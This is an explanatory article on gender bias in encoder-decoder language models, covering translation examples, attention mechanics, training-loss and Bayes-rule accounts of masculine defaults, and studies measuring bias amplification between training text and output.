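# Gender bias in language generation: how encoder-decoder models carry stereotypes from training text into their sentences

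## How an encoder-decoder model writes a sentence, and what gender bias means

Gender bias in language generation is the tendency of software that writes text to favour one gender or follow gender stereotypes. Researchers have studied it most in machine translation, where the output language often requires a masculine or feminine form that the input language lacks. According to *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a survey by Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021), the problem was described by 2004 in a manual check of English-to-German output. It became better known in 2014 through the historian of science Londa Schiebinger. She had run one of her interviews through a commercial translator, which repeatedly called her "he" despite several feminine words in the text. She told Google and other language-processing experts, who by her account listened for about twenty minutes and answered, "We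 can fix that!" *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, by Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), reviewed 133 papers from the following decade and concluded that no simple technical fix exists.

Most of those papers are about neural translation systems, and most such systems have been encoder-decoder models. In these networks, one part, the encoder, reads the input, and another, the decoder, writes the output word by word.

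### One sentence from English into Spanish

The sentence "The doctor finished her shift" can be translated into Spanish as *La doctora terminó su turno*. In English, only "her" shows the doctor's gender; such a word is called a gender cue. In Spanish, the article *la* and the noun *doctora* show it, while *su*, the translation of "her", would be the same for a man. The model therefore has to use the fourth English word to choose the first two Spanish words.

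The model begins by splitting the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the now dominant Transformer design, used a list of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer ones are split into pieces. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2023) collected masculine and feminine names for 40 occupations in German, Spanish and Hebrew, and found that translation models tend to break the feminine forms, such as *doctora*, into more pieces. The accuracy gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical forms grew with the gap in token count, but token count had no detectable effect of its own once the researchers accounted for how often each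 form occurred in the training text. With only 45 to 67 word pairs per language, the test could have missed a small effect, but frequency is clearly the larger influence.

The encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original Transformer), and revises the vectors through a stack of layers. The central operation in each layer is self-attention. From every token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the scores into weights, and gives that token the weighted sum of the values:

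Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the length of a key, and softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. If the query from "doctor" matches the key from "her", the vector for "doctor" takes in information from "her" and can represent a female doctor. The network learns its queries and keys from examples, so this match is not guaranteed. It learns to link the two words only to the extent that doing so helps it predict the translations in its training text.

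The decoder then writes the translation one token at a time, with two kinds of attention. Self-attention covers the Spanish tokens already on the page. Cross-attention compares a query from the decoder with keys from the encoder's vectors, so that any part of the English sentence can bear on the next Spanish token. A final layer scores every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole translation y, given an input x, is the product of the steps:

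P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x)

At the first step the main candidates are *El* and *La*. Suppose, with invented figures, that *El* gets a probability of 0.50 and *La* 0.42. The cue "her" raises the probability of *La* if the encoder has linked it to "doctor" and cross-attention picks up the link. The target-side prior works against the cue. This prior is the decoder's tendency to favor one word over another before it uses the input, and it comes from text in the output language. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual methods for turning probabilities into words: greedy search takes the most probable token at each step, beam search keeps the few most probable partial sentences and returns the best one at the end, and sampling draws at random from the likelier tokens. Greedy search writes *El* here,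 as it would if the figures were 0.90 and 0.02.

By the second step, the decoder's self-attention also processes *El*. *El doctora* is ungrammatical, so *doctor* will take nearly all the probability from *doctora*, even if cross-attention now finds the cue. This is why Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, include the article when they study how models translate occupations into Italian, where gender first appears in the article. The finished sentence, *El doctor terminó su turno*, is fluent, and a reader who has only the Spanish cannot tell that the doctor was a woman.

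Encoder-decoder models are older than the Transformer. The early ones used recurrent networks, which process a sentence step by step, and compressed the source sentence into one vector of fixed length. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) let the decoder search the source sentence for the relevant parts, a method now called attention. Vaswani and colleagues then removed the recurrence and kept the attention, which produced the Transformer.

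Decoder-only models, the kind behind most current chatbots, have no separate encoder and treat prompt and answer as one continuous text. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* that a single self-attention module does the work of three modules in an encoder-decoder model. Each token can use information only from earlier tokens. The vector for "doctor" therefore cannot include information from "her", which comes later, so the model has to connect the two words while it writes the translation. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoders for general-purpose tasks, though the older design can still have advantages where input and output are clearly separate texts.

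### How languages mark gender

Languages differ in how much gender a sentence has to show. The 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues sorts them into three groups. Genderless languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, mark gender only in a few basic words like those for "sister" and "brother". Notional gender languages, such as English and Danish, also mark it in pronouns. Grammatical gender languages, such as Spanish and Arabic, assign every noun to a class, and for nouns that refer to people the class generally follows the person's gender. Articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs must then agree with the noun. In Turkish, "She is a good friend" becomes *O iyi bir arkadaş*, which can also mean "He is a good friend". In Spanish it becomes *Ella es una buena amiga*, in which every word except *es* is feminine.

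Translating from a language that marks little gender into one that marks more can force a choice that the source leaves open. "The professor helped the kid" does not specify either person's gender, yet Spanish normally requires *profesor* or *profesora*, and *niño* or *niña*. Human translators faced the same problem with the cook in Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*, whose gender is never stated. Translators into five grammatical gender languages had to make the character either a man or a woman. A human translator in doubt can usually look elsewhere in the text, but research systems often have no other text to use, since 118 of the 133 papers in the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues worked on isolated sentences.

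### Three faults

*El doctor terminó su turno* could come from a model that writes masculine forms for everyone, one that associates doctors with men, or one that failed to use the word "her" in the source sentence. Researchers often treat these faults as one, and a single wrong sentence is seldom enough to distinguish them.

The masculine default is the tendency to write masculine forms regardless of the occupation or the cue. For many years, Google Translate gave only the masculine *professore* as the Italian translation of "professor". Manna and colleagues took English sentences about people in various occupations, replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and had three decoder-only models translate them into Italian. Where their software could detect a gender, two of the models used the masculine about 85% of the time, and the third, which had further training on translation instructions,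 used it 75% of the time. Most of the sentences used occupations from a list in which half are held mostly by women, so stereotypes alone would have produced a far more even split. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) reports a similar pattern in translation from Basque into languages such as Spanish and French. Every system preferred masculine forms, and the occupation had only a limited effect on the choice of gender.

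A stereotypical association is a learned link between a gender and a role or trait. The Finnish pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she". In February 2025, Savoldi and colleagues gave DeepL and Google Translate the sentences *Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja*, and both services returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The Finnish contains no gender cue for the systems to miss, and a masculine default would have produced "he" for the nurse too.

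A model can also contradict a gender cue that the input states. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) gives the sentence "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room", in which "he" refers to the housekeeper. ChatGPT translated "the housekeeper" into Italian as the feminine *la governante*. The masculine default cannot explain this error, because the output is feminine; the association of housekeepers with women has overridden "he". The reverse happens to women in occupations associated with men. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives the example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", in which "her" refers to the doctor, but a biased Spanish version has the masculine *el doctor*.

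Sometimes a system translates the gender cue correctly and fails only to connect it with the noun, so "ignoring" is too crude a word. Stanovsky and colleagues also had Google Translate render a sentence about a baker, referred to as "she", who always messes up the kitchen. The Spanish output used the masculine *el panadero* for the baker and, later in the same sentence, the feminine pronoun *ella*.

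Researchers separate these faults by changing the input. They test for the default with a sentence that has no gender cue, and for the stereotype by comparing results across occupations. To test whether a model uses the cue, they change only "she" to "he" and see whether the noun in the output changes. Two inputs that differ only in this way are called a minimal pair.

In Spanish and French, the masculine is also the conventional form for a person of unknown gender, so using *profesor* once for an unidentified professor is not a mistranslation. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, treats the surplus of masculine choices in ambiguous sentences as evidence that models follow a male-centred rule of thumb. The counts alone cannot distinguish such a rule from ordinary grammatical convention. The convention may still be harmful, since the 2025 review by Savoldi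 and colleagues cites research suggesting that generic masculine forms affect how people picture the typical human being. In these ambiguous cases, the term "bias" should refer to the skew over many sentences rather than to a single masculine choice. When the source refers to the person as "her", the convention does not justify a masculine translation.

### Whom it harms, and what "bias" means

Scholars distinguish allocational harm from representational harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) defines allocational harm as the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, among social groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. A translation system causes representational harm when it uses masculine forms for women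 doctors, which makes them less visible, or when it reserves feminine forms for nurses, which is stereotyping.

The same event can involve both representational and allocational harm. In a 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues argued that translation services are a resource, so a woman who translates her own biography and has to correct every masculine form gets worse service than a man does. *What the Harm?* (2024), a study of people who use machine translation, takes up the same argument. Manna and colleagues class the under-representation of women in male-dominated professions as allocational, whereas the 2021 survey classes under-representation as representational. The survey's usage is more helpful because it reserves "allocational" for cases in which somebody loses time, money, work or quality of service.

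Blodgett and colleagues criticised this kind of loose usage. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explain what behaviour is harmful, in what way, or to whom. About 16% gave only vague reasons for the work or none, and 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often discussing system performance instead. Thirty papers cited allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Even researchers working on the same task, such as translation, used "bias" to mean different things. Blodgett and colleagues recommend stating the harm and the reasoning behind it, drawing on research outside computer science about language and social hierarchy, and engaging with the people the systems affect. Savoldi and colleagues found in 2025 that the problem had persisted, with only 58 of 108 papers explicitly about gender bias in translation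 discussing possible harm to disadvantaged groups.

Here gender bias means a model's systematic tendency to supply a gender that the input does not state, or to contradict one that it does, in a way that favours one gender or follows a stereotype. It harms the people whom the text misdescribes, especially women but also men in occupations associated with women, and it harms users who must find and correct the errors. This definition is wider than that of Manna and colleagues, which covers only sentences with a clear gender cue, but it does not treat every masculine form in an ambiguous sentence as an error.

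The definition doesn't specify how many genders there are, but most studies assume two. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, examined 176 papers in two batches and found that 94% of the first and 82% of the second treated gender as binary. About half never clearly defined gender, and many confused grammatical gender with social gender. Stańczak and Augenstein, in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 304 papers and also found that most research treats gender as binary. Some research covers people outside the two categories, but *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) observes that authors usually classify it as research on anti-LGBTQIA+ bias and discuss it separately.

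Recognising only two genders limits what the tests can measure. Some Spanish speakers use new endings that are neither masculine nor feminine, as in *Elle es une buene amigue*. Software limited to two genders would probably label such a noun "unknown", and the most common scoring procedure for translated occupations counts "unknown" as wrong.

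## Theory: why learning from text favours the more frequent gender

Translation models learn to link doctors with men from the words that surround "doctor" in the training text, not from a hand-written rule. Researchers first measured these links in word vectors, which are much simpler than a translation model.

### Word vectors

The usual methods for learning word vectors, or word embeddings, give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so "nurse" can end up near "she" even if few sentences contain both. A cruder method, used by Bordia and Bowman in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019), counts how often a word occurs near feminine and near masculine words and takes the logarithm of the ratio. These counts can mislead. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that "male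 nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", partly because writers leave common assumptions unsaid. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to the feminine words because it draws on all the contexts in which the word appears.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used word vectors, each made up of 300 numbers, that the word2vec method had learned from Google News articles. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction, and every occupation has a position along it. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist lay at the feminine end, and maestro, skipper and philosopher near the masculine end. These positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is. The pattern also appeared in vectors that another method, GloVe, had learned from web pages, where the occupations' positions correlated at 0.81 with those in the first set.

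The same team used a program to search for pairs of words that differ in the way "she" and "he" differ. Ten people rated each of the 150 pairs it found. At least half the raters called the pair appropriate in 72 cases, such as queen and king, and stereotyped in 29, such as nurse and surgeon. The search looked for gendered pairs, so 29 in 150 does not estimate how much of the vocabulary carries a stereotype.

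Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test of association. For each first name w, they calculated how much closer its vector lies to career words than to family words:

s(w) = mean cos(w, career words) − mean cos(w, family words)

The cosine (cos) is largest when two vectors point the same way. The effect size is the mean of s for male names minus its mean for female names, divided by the standard deviation over all the names. It was 1.81, and the maximum possible is 2. Similar tests gave 1.06 for mathematics against the arts and 1.24 for science against the arts, with men more closely associated with mathematics and science. How strongly the vectors associated 50 occupation words with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in American labour statistics.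 The vectors therefore reflected a real division of labour, in addition to any prejudice in the text.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that the association test systematically overestimates bias. Using their own measure, they found that a standard form of word2vec does not, on average, make most words more gendered than they are in the training text, but it does amplify the association for words that already carry a gender stereotype.

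An encoder-decoder model also starts from one vector per token, so "doctor" may enter the encoder with a masculine association before self-attention adds information from "her". But the model learns its vectors by training on translation, and later layers revise them for each sentence. The word-vector studies show that ordinary text contains enough information for a network to learn the stereotype. Whether a translation model writes the masculine form depends on what its training penalises.

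### What the training loss favours

During training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token, and the loss measures how little probability it gave to the token that the human translator actually wrote:

L = −log p(correct token)

The average of this quantity over the training text is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the network to lower it. Suppose that the English sentences about a professor contain no gender cue, and that the Spanish side has *profesor* in 70% of them and *profesora* in 30%. If the model gives *profesor* a probability of p and *profesora* the rest, the average loss is

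L(p) = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), so p = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the loss at this value is 0.611, compared with 0.693 for a model that treats the two forms equally and 0.765 for one that gives *profesor* a probability of 0.9. Training thus pushes the model away from both an even split and exaggeration, so a perfectly trained model keeps the skew of its training text.

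This result holds separately for each kind of context that the model can distinguish. Where the English has "her" and the translators kept the gender, nearly all the translations in the training text are feminine, and the same loss favours *la doctora*. Perfect training therefore explains a masculine skew in ambiguous sentences but not *El doctor* as a translation of "The doctor finished her shift". A model makes that error only if it has learned the frequency of the Spanish forms better than it has learned to use the English pronoun.

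### Prior odds and source evidence

Bayes' rule separates these two kinds of knowledge. Let m be the phrase *El doctor*, f the phrase *La doctora* and x the English sentence. Then

P(m | x) / P(f | x) = [P(m) / P(f)] × [P(x | m) / P(x | f)]

The first factor on the right is the odds from the target-side prior. The second is the evidence from the source, or how much more likely this English sentence would be if the Spanish were masculine than if it were feminine. A cue such as "her" should make the second factor very small.

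In the earlier invented example, *El* has a probability of 0.50 and *La* 0.42, which gives odds of 1.19 to 1. If *El doctor* is nine times as frequent as *La doctora* in Spanish text, the model's use of "her" has cut the odds by a factor of about 7.6, but making *La* more likely would have taken a factor of more than nine. Suppose instead that *enfermera*, a female nurse, is four times as frequent as *enfermero*, and that the English sentence contains "his". A cue of the same strength turns odds of 1 to 4 for the masculine into 1.9 to 1, and the model correctly writes the masculine.

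In 2025, Manna and colleagues reported that translation models follow masculine cues more consistently than feminine ones when the cue contradicts the stereotype. This asymmetry could result from a general bias towards the masculine or from the models having learned masculine pronouns better, and both explanations are consistent with the equation.

In this equation, a masculine default means that the prior odds favour men across occupations in general. A stereotype means that those odds differ between occupations, such as doctor and nurse. If the model fails to use the cue, the evidence factor stays too close to one.

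Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used this split in an experiment in *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*. They trained a French-to-English translation model and, on the English half of the same 4.8 million sentence pairs, a language model without access to the French. The language model gives the prior, p(token | preceding English words), and the translation model gives p(token | preceding English words, French sentence). Their test sentences follow the pattern "The baker has finished his work". French *son* can mean "his" or "her", so the translation model must get the gender from the French article or noun. "His" is twice as frequent as "her" in the training text, and the language model favours "his" even more strongly than that.

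When the beginning of an output strongly predicts what follows, encoder-decoder models also tend to rely on it too much and ignore the input, which yields fluent sentences that do not convey the original meaning (*Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks*, 2018). This is called "explaining away", because once one cue is enough for a prediction, the others contribute less. *The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) avoids the problem by using Bayes' rule. One network estimates how probable an output is, and another estimates how well that output accounts for the input. This system outperformed direct models in summarisation and translation, but overall performance does not show whether it handled gender better.

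### How 70:30 becomes 100:0

In the earlier example of professors without a gender cue, suppose the model has learned the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 exactly. Greedy search picks the more probable word, so it writes *profesor* in every one of these sentences, and a 70:30 split in the training text becomes 100:0 in the output. This is bias amplification, and it happens even though the learned probabilities are correct. Beam search also looks for the most probable output, so the same argument applies to it, but only experiments can establish how large the effect is in practice.

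Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, proved a general version for calibrated classifiers, whose predictions of 70% are correct 70% of the time. If the input contains no useful information, picking the most probable class assigns every case to the majority. If the input settles every case, there is no amplification. In between, the amplification is at most the average probability that the classifier gives to wrong answers. For the professors, that average is 0.42 and the amplification is 0.30.

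Informative cues therefore reduce the skew towards masculine forms. For example, suppose 70 of 100 sentences about doctors refer to men, and 60 of the 100 contain a cue that the model uses perfectly. If the sentences with and without a cue have the same 70:30 split, the model writes 42 masculine forms in the 60 sentences with a cue. It uses the masculine in all 40 sentences without one, so 82% of the output is masculine, compared with 100% if there were no cues.

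Dong and colleagues measured how much choosing the most probable label can undercount a minority, though they studied racial labels in American voter files rather than text. In North Carolina, a commercial file that used the most probable label counted 28.2% fewer African-American voters than the voters' own reports did. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this shortfall, and choosing the most probable label accounted for the other 11.9.

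Sampling in proportion to the probabilities would remove the second part but reduce accuracy. In North Carolina, it lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 77.6%. In the professor example, always writing *profesor* agrees with the human translation 70% of the time, whereas sampling agrees 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Dong and colleagues could match the predicted proportions with almost no loss of accuracy by choosing the labels for the whole file together. A translation service cannot do this if it answers one request at a time.

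### Why confident masculine predictions teach the encoder little

Training changes each parameter according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. If zⱼ is the score that softmax converts into the probability pⱼ of token j, the loss for the correct token c becomes

L = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and its derivative with respect to the correct token's score is

∂L/∂z_c = p_c − 1

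The gradient is −0.1 if "his" is correct and already has a probability of 0.9, but −0.8 if "her" is correct and has a probability of 0.2. This gradient passes back through the decoder and cross-attention to the encoder, scaling the weight changes in each.

Wisniewski and colleagues argue that the decoder can often predict "his" from frequency alone, so these examples, which are the majority, give the encoder only a weak training signal. Training therefore does little to teach the encoder that the gender of a French noun matters for an English pronoun.

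An uneven gender split weakens the training signal for a gender cue slightly when the split is moderate and greatly when it is extreme. Let the score for "his" minus the score for "her" be b + ws, where b is the prior, s is +1 for a masculine cue and −1 for a feminine one, and w is the weight the model gives to the cue. Suppose the model has learned the frequencies but not yet the cue, so w is zero. In 100 examples with a 70:30 split, the masculine ones push b up by 70 × 0.3 = 21 and the feminine ones push it down by 30 × 0.7 = 21, so b stays where it is. Both groups push w up, by a total of 42. The total would be 50 with an even split and only 9.5 with a 95:5 split.

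The training text of Wisniewski and colleagues has a ratio of about two to one between "his" and "her", which gives about 44, only slightly less than an even split would give. The overall imbalance is therefore too mild to deprive the encoder of training signal. The argument works better for much more uneven contexts, such as an occupation that is almost always masculine in the text. Even there, the few feminine examples supply half of the total push, because the model makes much larger errors on them.

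The broader theory behind this is "gradient starvation", a term coined in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for cases in which frequent features use up the gradient and the network learns rarer ones more slowly. In one demonstration, a network trained on pictures in which all the dogs were brightened and all the cats darkened learned brightness at the expense of everything else. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the analysis to simplified networks trained with cross-entropy. The parallel with gender is incomplete because brightness identified every dog correctly, whereas a masculine prior is wrong for every woman. Those errors keep producing large gradients, so the theory predicts slow learning of the gender cue more firmly than permanent neglect of it.

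### Assumptions and tests

The amplification argument assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) drew 128 translations at random for each test sentence, so that the results would reflect the model's probabilities and not only its most probable translation. In one sentence, a mechanic called to say that "they" had completed the repair. OPUS-MT, a family of encoder-decoder translators, always made the mechanic masculine in Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. When the pronoun was "she", 43 of the 128 Spanish translations made the mechanic feminine.

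For this sentence, the skew was already present in the model's probabilities, before any step that picks the most probable word. None of the 128 samples used the feminine, which suggests odds of some tens to one against it, although the sampling method discards very improbable tokens. "She" reduced those odds to about two to one, a large effect, but the masculine remained more likely. The sample is not enough to tell whether the model exaggerated the skew in its training text, because *mecánica* may be just as rare there for a woman who repairs cars. A proper test would compare the model's probabilities with the training-text counts for the same occupation in the same kind of sentence.

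General measures of calibration may miss differences related to gender. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), which studies large language models, finds that the standard score is insensitive when sentences differ only in gender, and proposes a version that takes gender into account.

The prior is also hard to separate from the evidence. The "they" sentences of Manna and colleagues contain no gender cue but still name the English occupation, so the masculine share in the output reflects more than a preference learned from Italian alone. Training on instructions weakened the masculine default and raised the share of minimal pairs that the model translated correctly in both versions from 12% to 37%. This rise could come from a weaker prior, which the same cue would overturn more often, or from better use of the cue. Comparing the model's odds of a masculine translation when the same sentence contains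 "he", "she" or "they" would help to distinguish these explanations. The difference between the odds for "he" and "she" measures the strength of the cue, and the odds for "they" give the baseline without it.

Researchers can test the gradient argument by comparing the gradients that masculine and feminine examples produce in the encoder, as Wisniewski and colleagues did. Doing this on a trained model shows where errors remain, but not how they arose. A more direct test would be to train several models on the same sentences with different proportions of masculine and feminine forms, and check during training how soon each encoder begins to link the noun with its cue.

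## Comparing the training text with what models generate

Suppose 90% of the doctors in a Spanish training text are called *doctor* and 10% *doctora*, while most nurses are called *enfermera*. A model could copy the ratio for each occupation. It could also learn only that masculine forms are more common overall, and favor them for every occupation. Or its output could be more skewed than the training text. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers compare word counts in the training text and the output. Few companies release their training text, so most of the evidence comes from small or fully open models.

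### Words that occur near "he" and "she"

Bordia and Bowman made this comparison for models that write freely, with no input to translate. For a word w, the log-ratio score mentioned earlier is

bias(w) = log [P(w | feminine words nearby) / P(w | masculine words nearby)]

A positive score means the word is associated more with women than with men. The score is meant to measure this association regardless of whether the text mentions men more often. A gendered word counted as nearby if it was within ten words on either side. In a second version, every gendered word counted, but its weight shrank with distance.

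They trained a recurrent network on each of three collections of text: the Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) and a sample of news from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They then had each network write about a million words. With the ten-word window, the average size of the score fell from 0.83 in the Penn Treebank to 0.74 in the output, from 0.80 to 0.70 for WikiText-2, and from 0.72 to 0.51 for the news. They also fitted a line predicting each word's score in the output from its score in the training text. The slopes were 0.40, 0.29 and 0.22, where a slope of one would mean faithful copying.

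By these measures, the models weakened the associations, but Bordia and Bowman call their results on amplification mixed, and some words became more skewed. In the news text, "fragile" went from 0.44 to 0.94 and "leadership" from −0.25 to −0.74. Bordia and Bowman picked these words to illustrate their remedy, so they do not represent the whole vocabulary.

The set-up also made amplification hard to find. The networks sampled each word in proportion to its probability instead of always choosing the most probable word, which would turn a 70:30 split into 100:0. And because the scores of rare words are based on only a few occurrences, they partly reflect chance. A model that generalises will not reproduce these chance differences, and this lowers the slope even if the model keeps the stereotypes in full.

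Their remedy was an extra term in the training loss:

penalty = λ‖NB‖²

N holds the vectors of words that should be neutral, and B holds the directions that separate pairs such as "man" and "woman". The penalty grows as the neutral words move along those directions, and λ sets its weight. On the news text, the average score fell from 0.51 without the penalty to 0.34 at λ = 0.5, then rose to 0.62 at λ = 1. On the Penn Treebank, it fell from 0.74 to 0.63 at λ = 0.01, then rose to 0.84 at λ = 1, slightly above the training text's score. Bordia and Bowman attribute the rise to instability in the model.

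They report the same pattern for the distance-weighted version, but their average scores show an improvement only for WikiText-2. On the other two collections, every model with the penalty scored worse than the model without it, so whether the penalty worked depends on the measure used.

*Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the score, applying it to German output. It first strips the suffixes that mark a noun as feminine, then compares the words in texts about women with those in texts about men. This can reveal a stereotype in the output but not where it came from.

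### Amplification in image labels

*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) gives a much-cited example of amplification. Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a system to label photographs with an activity and the person doing it, rather than to write sentences. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16% of the system's labels. For "serving", the share of men fell from 40% to 12%, and for "tuning" it rose from 88% to 100%.

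The average increase was much smaller than in these cases. Across 212 activities, the existing skew grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and only 45.75% of the activities showed any amplification. In a second collection, which paired people with 66 kinds of object, the skew grew by an average of 3.6 points, and about two thirds of the objects showed amplification. The effect was larger where the training pictures were already lopsided, with a gain of 7.2 points for activities with a split of more than 70:30.

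The system chose the highest-scoring combination of labels for each picture, a method that the theory predicts will amplify bias, whereas Bordia and Bowman used sampling. The two studies differ in too many other ways for this contrast to be conclusive. Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence with a correction that changed only the final choice of labels. It required the gender ratio of each activity across the test set to stay within 0.05 of the training ratio. Amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, and accuracy hardly changed. Changing how the system chooses labels can therefore remove much of the amplification without retraining.

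### Counting speakers and counting words

In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2018) matched sentences in Europarl, the translated proceedings of the European Parliament, to the members who spoke them. Men spoke 67.39% of the 1.44 million English–French sentences. Women's share was 32–33% in all ten language pairs they used for their translation models.

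The speaker's gender matters for a sentence like "I am happy", which becomes *je suis heureux* for a man and *je suis heureuse* for a woman. But the share of male speakers is not the share of masculine words. Men also talk about women, and few sentences in Europarl use "I". One of the team's models wrote *heureux* for a woman, as the imbalance would suggest, yet it also wrote *vice-présidente* for a man. (The team then added a tag for the speaker's gender to each sentence, a remedy that belongs with the other corrections.)

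Eluz and colleagues counted word forms in a sample of the OPUS-MT translators' training text and found that accuracy correlated with the frequency of each form. Because the correlation covers masculine and feminine forms together, a general advantage for masculine forms could produce it without any word-by-word learning. Further training on equal numbers of "He is the …" and "She is the …" sentences partly separated the two effects. It narrowed the accuracy gap between masculine and feminine forms, but widened the gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical forms in German and Spanish.

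### A speech translator with a public training corpus

In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) could search all of their models' training text, which is unusual, because the models had learned from a single public corpus, MuST-C. The models translate English speech directly into written Spanish, French or Italian. No word in "I have become a student" shows the speaker's gender, so the voice is the only cue to whether the Italian should use *diventato* (for a man) or *diventata* (for a woman).

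The team compared a Transformer that handles several languages with models that each translate into one language and use a Conformer encoder. A Conformer adds convolution (an operation over neighbouring stretches of sound) to self-attention. The team tested between 309 and 453 words per language and design, all referring to the speaker. They left out articles, which are too common to trace to a particular person.

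For each word they calculated how often the training text has the masculine form:

masculine share = count(*diventato*) / [count(*diventato*) + count(*diventata*)]

The average was 68% for Spanish and Italian and 71–72% for French. If the Transformer had always written the form of each word that was more common in the training text, about nine in ten of its choices would have been masculine, but only 55–57% were. The feminine form was the rarer one for 173 of the 197 feminine words it wrote in Spanish (88%), 130 of 152 in French (86%) and 140 of 152 in Italian (92%).

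This figure rules out simple copying of each word's majority form, but it is not by itself evidence that a model is good at overriding its training text. The masculine is the more common form for 89–93% of the words in the test, so a model that chose the gender from the voice alone would also produce the rarer form in about nine out of ten feminine cases. The Conformers, which use the voice far less well, have almost the same figure, 84–89%.

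The same counts show slight signs of word-specific learning. Across the three languages combined, the Transformer wrote the feminine for 53% of the words whose feminine form is more common in training, and for 42% of the rest. For the Conformers, the figures are 48% and 34%. Women may say the first group of words more often, so the difference need not come from frequency in training. Still, the counts better support Conti and colleagues' claim that the models do not *simply* replicate the training text than a claim that how often each form of a word appears in training has no effect.

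Raw counts of word forms also ignore what the word refers to. *Diventato* in the training text may describe a man, a project or a problem, and Spanish participles after *haber* take the masculine form whoever is speaking. So a masculine share of 68% does not mean that 68% of the people were men, although MuST-C has about twice as many male speakers as female ones. A count over the whole corpus also cannot show how often the feminine form appears when the speaker is a woman, an association that training encourages a model with audio input to learn.

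### Taking away the sound

To find out what the decoder does without the voice, Conti and colleagues replaced the encoder's entire output with zeros. The decoder then had nothing to go on but the words it had already written, and its probabilities approximate the target-side prior. They calculated its preference for the masculine as

p(masculine form) / [p(masculine form) + p(feminine form)]

The Transformer's decoder gave an average masculine probability of 0.76 for Spanish, 0.81 for French and 0.73 for Italian, all higher than the masculine share in the training text. The Conformers' decoders, trained on the same corpus, averaged 0.63–0.64, which is below that share. The training text alone therefore does not determine whether a model exaggerates the skew.

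The zeros do not isolate the prior perfectly. Without sound, the decoder's preference was 0.85–0.88 where the full Transformer had written a masculine word and 0.58–0.71 where it had written a feminine one. This difference must come from the words, perhaps from an earlier adjective already in the feminine form. A string of zeros is also unlike anything in the decoder's training data, although earlier work on speech recognition found that this method does as well as more complicated ones.

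With the sound restored, between 70% and 78% of the Transformer's feminine words were ones that the decoder alone had rated less probable than the masculine forms. For *diventata* in one sentence, the decoder alone gave odds of nearly 6 to 1 for the masculine, while the full model gave odds of about 100 to 1 for the feminine. By Bayes' rule, the voice multiplied the odds of the feminine by several hundred.

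The Conformers had the milder prior but relied on it more. Their preferences with and without sound correlated at 0.62–0.65, against 0.38–0.47 for the Transformer. Their accuracy suffered accordingly:

| Average over words about the speaker, range over three languages | Transformer | Conformers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gender for women | 77–81% | 39–50% |
| Correct gender for men | 91–94% | 73–77% |
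| Masculine preference without sound | 0.73–0.81 | 0.63–0.64 |
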